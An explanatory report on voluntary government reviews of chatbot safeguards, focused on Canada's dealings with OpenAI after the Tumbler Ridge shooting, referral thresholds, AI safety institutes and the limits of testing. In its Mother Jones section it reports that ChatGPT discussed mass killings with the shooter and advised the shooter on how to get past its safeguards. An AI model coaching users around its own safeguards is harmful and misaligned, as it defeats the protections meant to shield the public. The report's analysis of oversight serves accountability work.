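# Voluntary government reviews of consumer chatbot safeguards: how effective are they?

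## What is a voluntary government review of chatbot safeguards?

In a voluntary government review of chatbot safeguards, a public body examines how a company keeps its chatbot from causing harm, and the company may refuse, limit or end the examination without breaking a law. The safeguards for ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, range from how the American company OpenAI trains it to answer questions to how the company decides whether to tell the police about a user. Governments turn to voluntary reviews when they have no law that lets them require one. Britain, for example, has no dedicated AI safety law. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how the government has relied instead on summits and on new institutions that can test AI systems. The matter became pressing in Canada in February 2026, when ministers learned that OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT account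 of the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and had not told the police at the time.

### How a worrying conversation passes through the safeguards

Suppose that a user asks ChatGPT about a past mass shooting, returns to the subject over several evenings, and then starts asking about weapons and a particular building. The first safeguard is the model's training. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for tactics or plans that would help someone commit violence, but to answer neutral questions about violence without operational detail. So ChatGPT would probably answer the questions about the past shooting and refuse the ones about weapons. But a worrying series of messages may look harmless one at a time. OpenAI reports progress in detecting warning signs across long conversations, though CIO Insider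 reported that the company has also acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones.

Separate software scans the conversation as well. It includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When the software detects a problem, the user typically sees a warning or a blocked reply and may lose the option to share the chat, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The software can also refer the account to OpenAI's staff.

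Trained reviewers then read the flagged messages with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They may dismiss the case, escalate it for further review, or find that the user has broken the rules. For a serious breach, OpenAI disables the user's account, may ban their other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

A crisis message, by contrast, appears within the conversation and can come at any point. If the user in the example writes about suicide rather than hurting other people, ChatGPT offers local helplines and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager may get an alert when the software and the reviewers detect signs of acute distress. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that, for privacy reasons, OpenAI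 does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police.

When a user threatens other people, OpenAI's staff investigate further, using structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if they find an imminent and credible risk of harm. OpenAI both writes and applies this rule, called its referral threshold. It has made the rule more flexible, reasoning that a dangerous user may never state a target, a weapon and a time.

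The Tumbler Ridge account went through most of these steps. In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. The company banned it after human review, but did not find the credible and imminent planning that its threshold then required, according to the letter. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to ministers by two McGill University researchers (Owen and Hayes, 2026), adds that the system flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated whether to go to the police. A user in that position would have seen the ban but would not have known about the debate.

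| Safeguard | What the user sees | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A reply that declines all or part of the request | The training methods, and internal figures on how often refusals fail |
| Automated filter | Sometimes a warning or a blocked reply | The settings that decide what counts as a problem, and the full list of flags |
| Human review | Nothing, on OpenAI's description | The reviewers' reasoning, and the cases they dismiss |
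| Account ban | The loss of the account, and a chance to appeal | Any links to the user's other accounts |
| Crisis message | Helplines and advice to seek support | Records of when the message appears and when it does not |
| Police referral | Nothing, on OpenAI's description | The detailed criteria, and the cases that fell below the threshold |

People who don't use the chatbot see even less. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for the over 200 police referrals it made that quarter. Outsiders can't tell whether that number reflects a strict threshold or a loose one without knowing how many cases reviewers considered or how many they referred in earlier quarters. OpenAI plans to publish its first public safety report in early 2027. Nearly everything known about these layers comes from the company's own description,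 so a review would have to check that description before relying on it.

### Four ways to engage a company without legal powers

After an incident, a minister can ask a company for a review. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told OpenAI he wanted it to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether each should go to the national police. Because such a request starts from a known failure, it can call for a detailed search of a company's records. In this case, though, OpenAI would reread the messages itself, and the minister would depend on its account of the result. A voluntary review can also involve pressure. Owen and Hayes were already urging ministers to bring chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act, and the prospect of a law, known in regulation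 as a background threat, gives a company a reason to cooperate.

In a standing testing agreement, a company and a government institute agree, before anything has gone wrong, that the institute may test the company's models. The US government's AI testing centre has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and some research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). What the testers receive depends on the terms. Third parties can also interfere with access that depends on goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews,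 and that the institute regained access after 17 days.

Public commitments are promises that someone might later check a company against, but they involve no examination themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest American set, the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. CBS News also uses the phrase "morally binding" in the title of its report, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Describing the pledge this way amounts to conceding that it creates no legal duty. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' performance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center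 for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Outside testing does not require the developer's consent. A government tester can open an account, or download the model if the developer has published it, and try the product as any member of the public could. The US centre has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The centre therefore did not need Z.ai's agreement. With a consumer chatbot, however, an outside tester can check only what is in the middle column of the table above. They can count refusals and check that a helpline appears, but they cannot find out what a reviewer did with a flagged account.

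These forms overlap in practice. For example, Solomon's meeting with OpenAI led to a letter of new promises, including a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

### Reviewing a product that people already use

Reviewing a deployed chatbot differs from testing a model before release, even when the same institute does both. Before release, testers work with the model and a set of prepared tasks. The public has not yet used the product, so there are no complaints or bans to study, but the company can still delay the launch if the results are bad. After release, harm may already have happened, but reviewers can ask for real conversations, flags, appeals, referrals, and the cases that staff examined without taking action, none of which laboratory tests can provide.

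Those records matter because many failures lie outside the model. Rough notes the argument that safety depends on the setting in which people use an AI system as well as on what the system can do. The disputed decision in the Tumbler Ridge case was a human judgement about a threshold, and no test of the model's answers would have revealed it. But the records are also private messages, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong, so a company that hesitates to hand them over may have a legitimate privacy reason as well as a self-interested one.

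Another problem is that a deployed chatbot keeps changing. OpenAI says it continually revises its models, detection methods, review processes and escalation criteria in response to what it observes. It announces some of these changes. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks in October 2026. Under the new rules, teenagers lose access to practical weapons information even when they show no violent intent. Other changes are easy to miss. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations to a different model, GPT-5 Instant. Its announcement, quoted in BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*, promised that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked, so a user who missed the announcement would have had to think to ask.

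A change to the referral threshold is not visible in the chat window. A reviewer's findings therefore apply to the product as it was during the review, and they may stop being true without anyone outside the company knowing.

### The British, American and Canadian institutes

Britain, the United States and Canada each have a public institute that studies advanced AI. None of these institutes has a regulator's powers over AI companies.

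The UK's AI Security Institute was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It tests models before and after release. Its website, which carries its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Giving it that power would take legislation. The government may be moving towards such legislation. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

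The US centre also dates from November 2023, when the government announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News. It had no law of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

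NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate, which covers voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It does not include crisis messages or police referrals, so a government that wanted to know how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager would be asking the centre to work outside its stated priorities.

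Canada created the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with $50 million over five years. It sits within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department for industry and science. The department's *Question Period Note* says the institute works through research grants, government projects and partnerships, including a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian AI company Cohere. The institute's own description of its work lists research, joint testing with other countries' institutes, and guidance for developers, users and the public, but no enforcement role.

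The Canadian institute and the US centre are easy to confuse because both have used the acronym CAISI. The US centre's latest acronym is CAISSI, but its earlier publications and most reporting on it still use CAISI.

### What an effective review has to achieve

A voluntary review makes a chatbot safer in a way that people can rely on only if five things happen. The reviewer must see what matters, find the faults, and get the company to fix them. The fixes must then last, and the public must be able to check. A review can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

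A voluntary review of a company's threshold for referring cases to the police can fail in several ways. If the company shows the reviewer only the cases it referred, the reviewer won't see the ones it kept back, where the mistakes are likely to be. Even with the right files, the reviewer may lack the time or expertise to recognise a bad decision, so a clean report could mean either that nothing was wrong or that nobody noticed. A reviewer who does find a fault cannot order the company to fix it. And a company that loosens its threshold in the month of the review can tighten it again later without telling anyone.

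The public may be unable to check a review even when every earlier step goes well. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Tests under that framework might be excellent, but outsiders would have to take the government's and the company's word for it.

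Even a lasting, public improvement may not be a result of the review. O'Leary told the Canadian ministers that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months before they met. As O'Leary described them, the new rules would have led the company to refer the Tumbler Ridge account by the time of the meeting, so OpenAI had made that change before the government asked for anything.

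## What happened when Canada reviewed ChatGPT's safeguards?

On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned the account, the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, six of them children, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, only after the attack, a police spokesman confirmed (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The public learned of the ban on 20 February, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

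Evan Solomon, the AI minister, then called OpenAI's senior staff to Ottawa. He told senators in April that he had "summoned" them within 48 hours, according to the transcript in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As Owen and Hayes pointed out, no Canadian regulator had the power to scrutinise OpenAI's decision, so the summons had only political force and the company could have declined to come.

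The ministers of public safety, justice and culture joined the meeting on 24 February. Nobody discussed the details of the shooting because the police were still investigating, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*. The discussion covered OpenAI's general rules instead, and the ministers were dissatisfied. In a statement that BusinessWorld quoted, Solomon complained that OpenAI had presented no substantial new safety measures, though it had offered to return with proposals suited to Canada. The next day, two ministers signalled that Ottawa could act on AI safety, according to paNOW's *Ministers raise prospect of new AI safety regulations as shooting questions mount* (2026).

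### OpenAI's letter of 26 February

OpenAI responded two days after the meeting. O'Leary's reply mixed changes the company had already made with changes it promised to make, and the difference matters for judging what the ministers achieved.

The looser threshold for police referrals came from revisions OpenAI had already been making for months, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. O'Leary added a promise to the ministers that the company would keep refining the threshold with Canadian experts and look at how openly it reports on its referrals to police.

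The police contact point belongs to the second group. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police at the ministers' request, and this is the only promise the company credited to the ministers. It also has an obvious practical use. Solomon told the senators that OpenAI's system had sent reports to the FBI, and he wanted the reports to go straight to Canadian police.

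She also promised that ChatGPT would direct distressed users to help in their own country or region, that OpenAI would get better at catching banned users who open new accounts, and that it would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

When OpenAI made its promise about returning users, it also admitted that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it had not prevented the shooter from using the second account. OpenAI gave the second account to the police, but O'Leary did not tell the ministers what was in it.

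This second account weakens the letter's main reassurance, that OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police. A referral threshold applies only to conversations that reach a human reviewer. If OpenAI's software never flagged the second account, no reviewer would have seen it, and OpenAI would not have referred it however low the threshold was.

O'Leary did not say in the letter when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force before the shooting on 10 February, OpenAI missed a chance to revisit a closed case that met its new standard for calling the police, but it had no such chance if they took effect only afterwards. Either way, the case shows why it was sensible for Solomon to ask next that OpenAI apply the new standard to its old decisions.

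### What Sam Altman agreed to on 4 March

Solomon spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by video on 4 March. According to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), Solomon then announced that Altman had agreed to a list of actions. Several had already appeared in the letter, including the police contact point and local help for people in distress. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that Altman's commitments closely matched what the company had offered the week before.

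OpenAI made three new commitments. It would give the government a report on the systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders and repeat violators. It would apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged and tell the RCMP about any it should have referred. It also made some commitment to involve Canadian experts in its safety work.

Almost everything the public knows about the re-examination of old cases comes from Solomon. He told reporters that Altman had said the reassessments were already under way, but OpenAI would not comment on the request, according to Osman. A company spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman and Solomon had discussed stronger referral criteria and more attention to local context, but did not specifically confirm that OpenAI would review old cases. OpenAI may well have been doing so, but a promise that only the recipient has described is hard to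 enforce, even politically, because the company can later say it agreed to something narrower.

The promise of access for Canadian experts has a similar problem, since Solomon described it in different ways. In his written statement, he said OpenAI had committed to *assessing how* it would include Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts in its handling of high-risk Canadian cases. The same day, CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported him saying that Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into the company's safety office. By April he was telling senators that OpenAI had to let the Canadian institute in.

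These are three different arrangements. The first would allow OpenAI to consider the matter and decide against it. The second would put Canadians close to the people who decide about live cases. The third would let a government body study the company's methods but give it no part in the company's decisions. OpenAI could keep the first promise and still disappoint anyone who had heard the second.

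### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

The table sets each promise beside the public evidence, as of early December 2026, that OpenAI kept it.

| Promise | Who announced it | Public evidence that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|---|
| A more flexible referral threshold, with further refinement | OpenAI, 26 February | OpenAI's own description of the criteria, and its count of over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 |
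| A direct contact point for Canadian police | OpenAI, 26 February; Solomon, 4 March | No confirmation from OpenAI or the RCMP has come to light |
| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI, 26 February | OpenAI says it has improved detection, but has given no figures |
| Local help for people in distress | OpenAI, 26 February; Solomon, 4 March | OpenAI says ChatGPT offers local helplines, which any user can check |
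| Re-examination of old cases | Solomon, 4 March | Solomon's report that Altman said it was under way |
| A report to the government on new detection systems | Solomon, 4 March | No sign of delivery or publication has come to light |
| Access for Canadian experts | Solomon, 4 March, in differing terms | Solomon said in late April that the Canadian institute was still settling what it would receive |

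The government presented these promises as its achievement, but for most of them the public has only the word of the company or the minister. An empty cell in the right-hand column would not prove that OpenAI broke a promise. For example, the RCMP may have had a direct line to the company since March and seen no reason to announce it.

OpenAI and the RCMP could provide better evidence without publishing private messages. OpenAI could state how many old cases it reopened and how many of those it then sent to the RCMP. The RCMP could confirm in one sentence that the contact point exists. OpenAI could also report how many banned users it catches on new accounts and how long that takes, though it can't count the ones it never detects.

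The count of over 200 referrals cannot show that OpenAI loosened its threshold, because there is no baseline to compare it with. Solomon told senators that these companies handle 2.5 billion messages a day, so even a small change in what the software flags could alter the number of referrals.

Observers also disagree about whether a looser threshold is an improvement. Michael Geist, a professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot users to the police could harm privacy. He said most people would not want Google to monitor their email and report on it, and he saw no significant difference between email and chatbot conversations. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that the comparison fails because companies design chatbots, unlike email, to be agreeable and persuasive.

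In *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026), who studies health ethics at Simon Fraser University, argued that people confide in chatbots because the exchange feels private. If they come to expect a report to the police, the most vulnerable may stop talking. He added that nobody had studied this effect and that it had played no part in the public negotiations. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise on referrals and still leave some users worse off, and a review that counted only referrals would not detect that harm.

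### The Canadian institute's review

The Canadian institute was supposed to provide the informed outside review that the promises lacked. Solomon had said on 4 March that he would ask it to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office. BetaKit described a narrower plan, in which the institute would examine OpenAI's report on its new detection systems.

On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). Four days later he told senators that the institute was looking closely at the company's systems and would report back to him, so that the government could decide what kind of regulation would suit them best.

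On 30 April he gave reporters a different account. He said the process of getting access was not finished and the institute was still working out exactly what it would get from OpenAI, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026). He indicated that the two sides were negotiating over sensitive information about algorithms. When asked about their progress, he said they were probably a little beyond negotiating and the engagement was well under way.

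The simpler reading of the two statements is that Solomon claimed too much at a party convention in April and was more careful later in the month. The statements can be partly reconciled if "protocols" meant written procedures, such as the instructions that tell a reviewer when to escalate a case. The institute might have had all of those by 10 April and still have been asking for the detection software's settings or records of past decisions. But Solomon did not draw that distinction, and he did not present the second account as a correction.

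In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers judged the account against a rule that required credible and imminent planning. To find out whether they had judged the evidence sensibly, an outside reviewer would need more than the rule itself. They would need the flagged messages, or at least the staff's notes on them. Solomon seemed to see this problem when he said on 30 April, eight weeks after his call with Altman, that the government did not understand "what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold".

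As of early December 2026, no report by the institute on OpenAI appears to be public, almost eight months after Solomon said that work on it had begun. No public statement appears to confirm that he received one either. He may have received it as confidential advice, because he said in the Senate that the institute would report to him and did not promise to release the report. OpenAI's separate report on its detection systems may also have reached the government confidentially.

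A confidential report could still have helped ministers write a better law or prompted OpenAI to fix something, but outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or the review stalled over access in the spring. What happened to the report also matters because the government had tied its decision on regulation to the institute's findings.

### What *Mother Jones* published in September

On 24 September, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published the first public description of what the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts contained. Mark Follman, who wrote the article, said he had reviewed significant portions of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter, as Vennavally-Rao reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). He said the conversations were far more extensive and disturbing than the public had known.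 ChatGPT sometimes refused requests, but Follman reported that it had also discussed mass killings with the shooter and, on the second account, had advised the shooter on how to get past its safeguards.

The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that the article did not identify its sources, and OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the article's contents. OpenAI did not respond to the news agency, and Follman said it had declined to answer any of his questions over several months. The company was facing lawsuits from the British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses, which would make most companies cautious about commenting.

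Solomon called the account horrifying. His office said he had not previously been aware of the specific conversations in it, and added that the article raised serious questions about how OpenAI had responded to warning signs. Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT interactions*, reported a broader admission that Solomon had not known the extent of the shooter's interactions with the chatbot.

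BetaKit reported in March that OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the Canadian government. The public facts do not show that the company hid this central evidence from the review, and there are at least two reasonable explanations for not sharing it.

Privacy is one reason OpenAI could reasonably hesitate to give a minister the conversations without a formal legal demand from the police. They were a user's private messages and may have mentioned other people. The shooter's death and the public interest in the case might favour disclosure. But a government that wants companies to protect users' messages can hardly expect them to give those messages to politicians on request.

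The other explanation is the police investigation. Solomon cited it in September when he declined to discuss the details. It had already kept the shooting off the agenda on 24 February, so he may never have asked for the transcripts. The RCMP said in September that it had used all available legal processes to get relevant information from digital platforms, and that every company it had approached had complied. Its spokesman did not say directly whether officers had read the ChatGPT conversations. If they had, they would have had good reason not to show the transcripts to a minister while the case was open. Solomon would probably not know what the transcripts said if police and politicians were keeping a proper distance.

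These explanations work less well for facts about the safeguards. Follman said he still did not know whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account and, if they had, what the company did about it. OpenAI could answer that without revealing anything the shooter wrote. The answer would also show which part of the system needed repair, because either the software had failed to detect the account or staff had left it alone after it was flagged, repeating the June 2025 mistake. An institute with good access should have asked about this early. The police investigation might have prevented the institute from publishing the answer, but it is harder to see why it would have prevented the institute from learning it.

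Without the transcripts, the institute could still have done some testing of the behaviour that Follman described. A tester with an ordinary account can find out whether ChatGPT will help a user avoid its safeguards. But OpenAI may have changed the model since the shooter used it, and a test in April would not prove what the chatbot did the previous autumn. No public information shows whether the institute ran such tests, and the minister's office gave no indication in September that it had found this weakness.

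### Did the government's pressure work?

The government can point to the speed of OpenAI's response. The company brought no substantial new measures to Ottawa on 24 February, but it had put a list of them in writing by 26 February. Solomon said that eight days after the first meeting, OpenAI's chief executive had agreed to three more. Passing a law would have taken longer, and the government obtained these commitments without a fine or a court order. It also questioned other companies. Solomon told the senators that he had met Anthropic's leaders on the morning of 14 April and had raised how that company escalates worrying cases and protects children.

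The dates support part of this. Ministers asked for a police contact point, and OpenAI agreed to one within two days. It is very unlikely that the company would have written that letter that week without the meeting. But a national newspaper had exposed the company's decision four days before the meeting, and OpenAI might have offered some of the same changes anyway to calm its users and the press. The most important change, to the referral threshold, had begun months before the meeting and was not a result of it.

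OpenAI made promises quickly, but arranging for someone to check them went more slowly, and the government's influence over that work seems to have faded. In late February OpenAI was answering within days. By the end of April the institute was still negotiating over what it could see, the worst of the news coverage had passed, and Solomon was asking for patience, saying that "hard cases make bad laws."

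Bélisle-Pipon had anticipated this on 23 March, when he wrote that OpenAI was offering concessions to pre-empt binding legislation and that Canada would lose its advantage if ministers accepted them as enough. He thought any rational business without a regulator would offer the least that satisfied its critics while keeping control of its operations, and he did not accuse OpenAI of bad faith. The company had used its own judgement about the shooter's account and, he argued, would continue to do so, with what he called "a faster trigger". He wanted Parliament to set the threshold for referrals, and an independent body of professionals, rather than OpenAI's staff, to assess flagged conversations.

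On 30 April, Solomon said the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate. The government had not yet decided whether its promised online harms bill would cover chatbots at all. OpenAI was a party to the negotiations over access to its information, so it could delay a law without opposing it by taking a long time to agree. There is no public evidence that OpenAI deliberately did this, but the opportunity to do so is a more serious problem than the promises Bélisle-Pipon focused on.

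In other respects, his criticism of the government was harsher than the record supports. Ministers never accepted the promises as sufficient. Solomon called what OpenAI told them in February "disappointing and insufficient", and he told senators that Canada would not rely simply on self-regulation. There is a fair argument for learning how a system works before writing rules for it, particularly when the rules could send police to innocent people's homes. Canada had also been slow to legislate before OpenAI made its promises, since an earlier Online Harms Act had failed to become law.

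By late September the government had proposed a digital safety bill. On 29 September, five days after the *Mother Jones* article, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that fall. It was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had by then asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. Parliament still had the chance to legislate that Bélisle-Pipon feared it would lose, but it had taken the magazine's reporting to bring the subject back to the top of the agenda.

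Later reporting better supported his other criticism, made in March, that the promises regulated the people who use ChatGPT and not the system itself. Most of them concerned whom OpenAI would watch, ban or report. Only the promise about distressed users and de-escalation dealt with what the chatbot says back. Six months later, Follman described a chatbot whose own answers were a large part of the problem, and a direct line to the RCMP would not have changed those answers. In October 2026, after the article appeared, OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks, but nothing public connects the change to the Canadian institute's review.

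## What can a reviewer see when the company decides what to show?

Solomon said in April 2026 that the Canadian institute had OpenAI's "protocols", but the two sides were still negotiating afterwards over what else the company would hand over. Outside tests can't show how staff handled a flagged account, so what the institute could find depended on those negotiations.

Most outside assessors of AI work from public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of independent audits for AI developers. The paper calls this work valuable but insufficient. An outsider usually can't tell whether a result would hold under other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld its worst findings.

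### Testing with an ordinary account

A reviewer can open an ordinary account without the company knowing. They can pose as a user who asks about past mass shootings, then weapons, then a particular building over several evenings, and note when ChatGPT begins to refuse. They can reword the refused questions, check whether a message about suicide brings up a helpline in the right country, and repeat the tests after an update. This testing is good at finding bad answers and cases where a crisis message should have appeared but didn't, and the company can't influence the questions.

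Testing can miss faults that appear only in conditions the reviewer did not try. Imitating a conversation that runs for weeks takes weeks, so testers have a reason to keep their chats short, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short chats. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that changing the prompts in an evaluation can also significantly change the results. They quote the UK institute's own statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

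The reviewer also sees only the final reply, so they often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter. If the refusals later stop, the reviewer won't know which one needs repair.

### What a thousand clean tests prove

Even if a chatbot properly handles all 1,000 of a reviewer's test conversations about suicide or violence, it could still fail in many others.

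If the true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. When *n* is large, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the limit is about 0.3%, so the reviewer can rule out only failure rates higher than that.

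Suppose people have a million sensitive conversations with the chatbot each week. A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a week. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the reviewer couldn't tell from 1,000 clean tests. The reviewer would need 100,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to 30 failures a week. If just one of the original 1,000 tests had failed, the limit would rise to about 0.47%, or 4,700 failures a week.

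Real sets of tests rarely meet the two conditions. Suppose the 1,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded ten times, and the chatbot treats all ten versions alike. The reviewer then has only 100 independent tests, and the limit is about 3%, or 30,000 conversations a week. A representative sample is even harder to get, because testers have to guess how distressed or angry people write to a chatbot. The company has the actual conversations, so a reviewer who wants a representative sample needs its help, even for a test of the public product.

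Deliberate attack tests don't produce this kind of sample, because the experts trying to break the safeguards pick the prompts they think most likely to work and adapt each attempt to what they learned from the last. If half of their attempts succeed, that doesn't mean half of ordinary conversations go wrong. Nor do 1,000 failed attempts establish the 0.3% limit, because a more skilled attacker, or the same one with another week, might get through. Attack tests are the right way to find out whether a determined person can beat the safeguards, and one success is enough to show that it's possible. But a distressed teenager isn't trying to break the safeguards, so a review of a consumer chatbot also needs to measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

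No outside test can show whether a company refers the right users to the police. The user sees nothing when the company makes a referral. A tester would have to pose as someone about to commit violence, which could send officers to a real address and might break the law. If no officers came, the tester wouldn't know why. The software might have missed the conversation, an employee might have dismissed it, or the police might have received the report and decided not to act. Police records can't reveal the cases a company failed to report, because they include only the reports the police received.

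### What the company can open up

A company that cooperates can start by giving the reviewer test accounts. One might belong to an imaginary 15-year-old and be linked to a parent's account. Another might stay open after breaking the rules, so that testing can continue. The reviewer can find out which layer blocked a reply by switching the filters off on one account and leaving them on for another.

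The company and the reviewer could even run a drill. A tester would write a threatening series of messages, and the company's staff would handle the account without knowing it was a test. A manager who did know would stop any report before it reached the police. The drill would test every step from the first flag to the final decision. If the tester opened another account after a ban, it would also test whether the company notices banned users who return, which OpenAI failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

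The weakness of special accounts is that someone at the company knows which ones they are. The company might run them on different settings from the public's, by accident or on purpose. A careful reviewer would ask the same questions through an ordinary account and compare the answers.

Reviewers can learn little about safeguards from some kinds of special access. Developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's announcement of the centre's May 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure how much the underlying model could help with, say, a cyberattack, but not whether the safeguards work.

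A reviewer can find a bad rule by reading a company's written policies. Before the shooting, an outsider who read OpenAI's old requirement of imminent planning could have asked what staff were supposed to do about a user who seemed dangerous but never mentioned a date. A reviewer can also compare the internal policies with the company's public description of them. But the documents don't show whether staff follow them, so a reviewer who has nothing else might approve an excellent rule that overworked staff apply in a few seconds per case.

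A reviewer who obtains the filter's settings and error rates can see how much work the filter creates for those staff. Filters miss some dangerous conversations and flag some harmless ones, and making a filter more sensitive usually reduces the misses but increases the false alarms. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and the filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the 90 real cases. A reviewer who saw those figures would have good reason to ask how long each employee spends on a flag.

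The company may not know how many dangerous conversations its filter misses. In this example, ten would remain among roughly 990,000 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing any of them. It makes more sense to start from known harm, such as attacks the police have investigated, and check whether the filter had flagged the attackers' accounts.

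Records of flagged cases are the evidence closest to the decision that went wrong in June 2025, but a company that picks the files itself may choose the cases it handled best. The reviewer should therefore get a numbered list of all flagged cases, including the dismissed ones, and draw a random sample from it.

Hindsight can also mislead the reviewer, because warning signs look obvious in the file of someone who went on to kill. The reviewer could mix that file with similar ones and hide the outcomes from the expert who rereads them. Even then, the files won't include conversations that the software missed, possibly including those on the shooter's second account.

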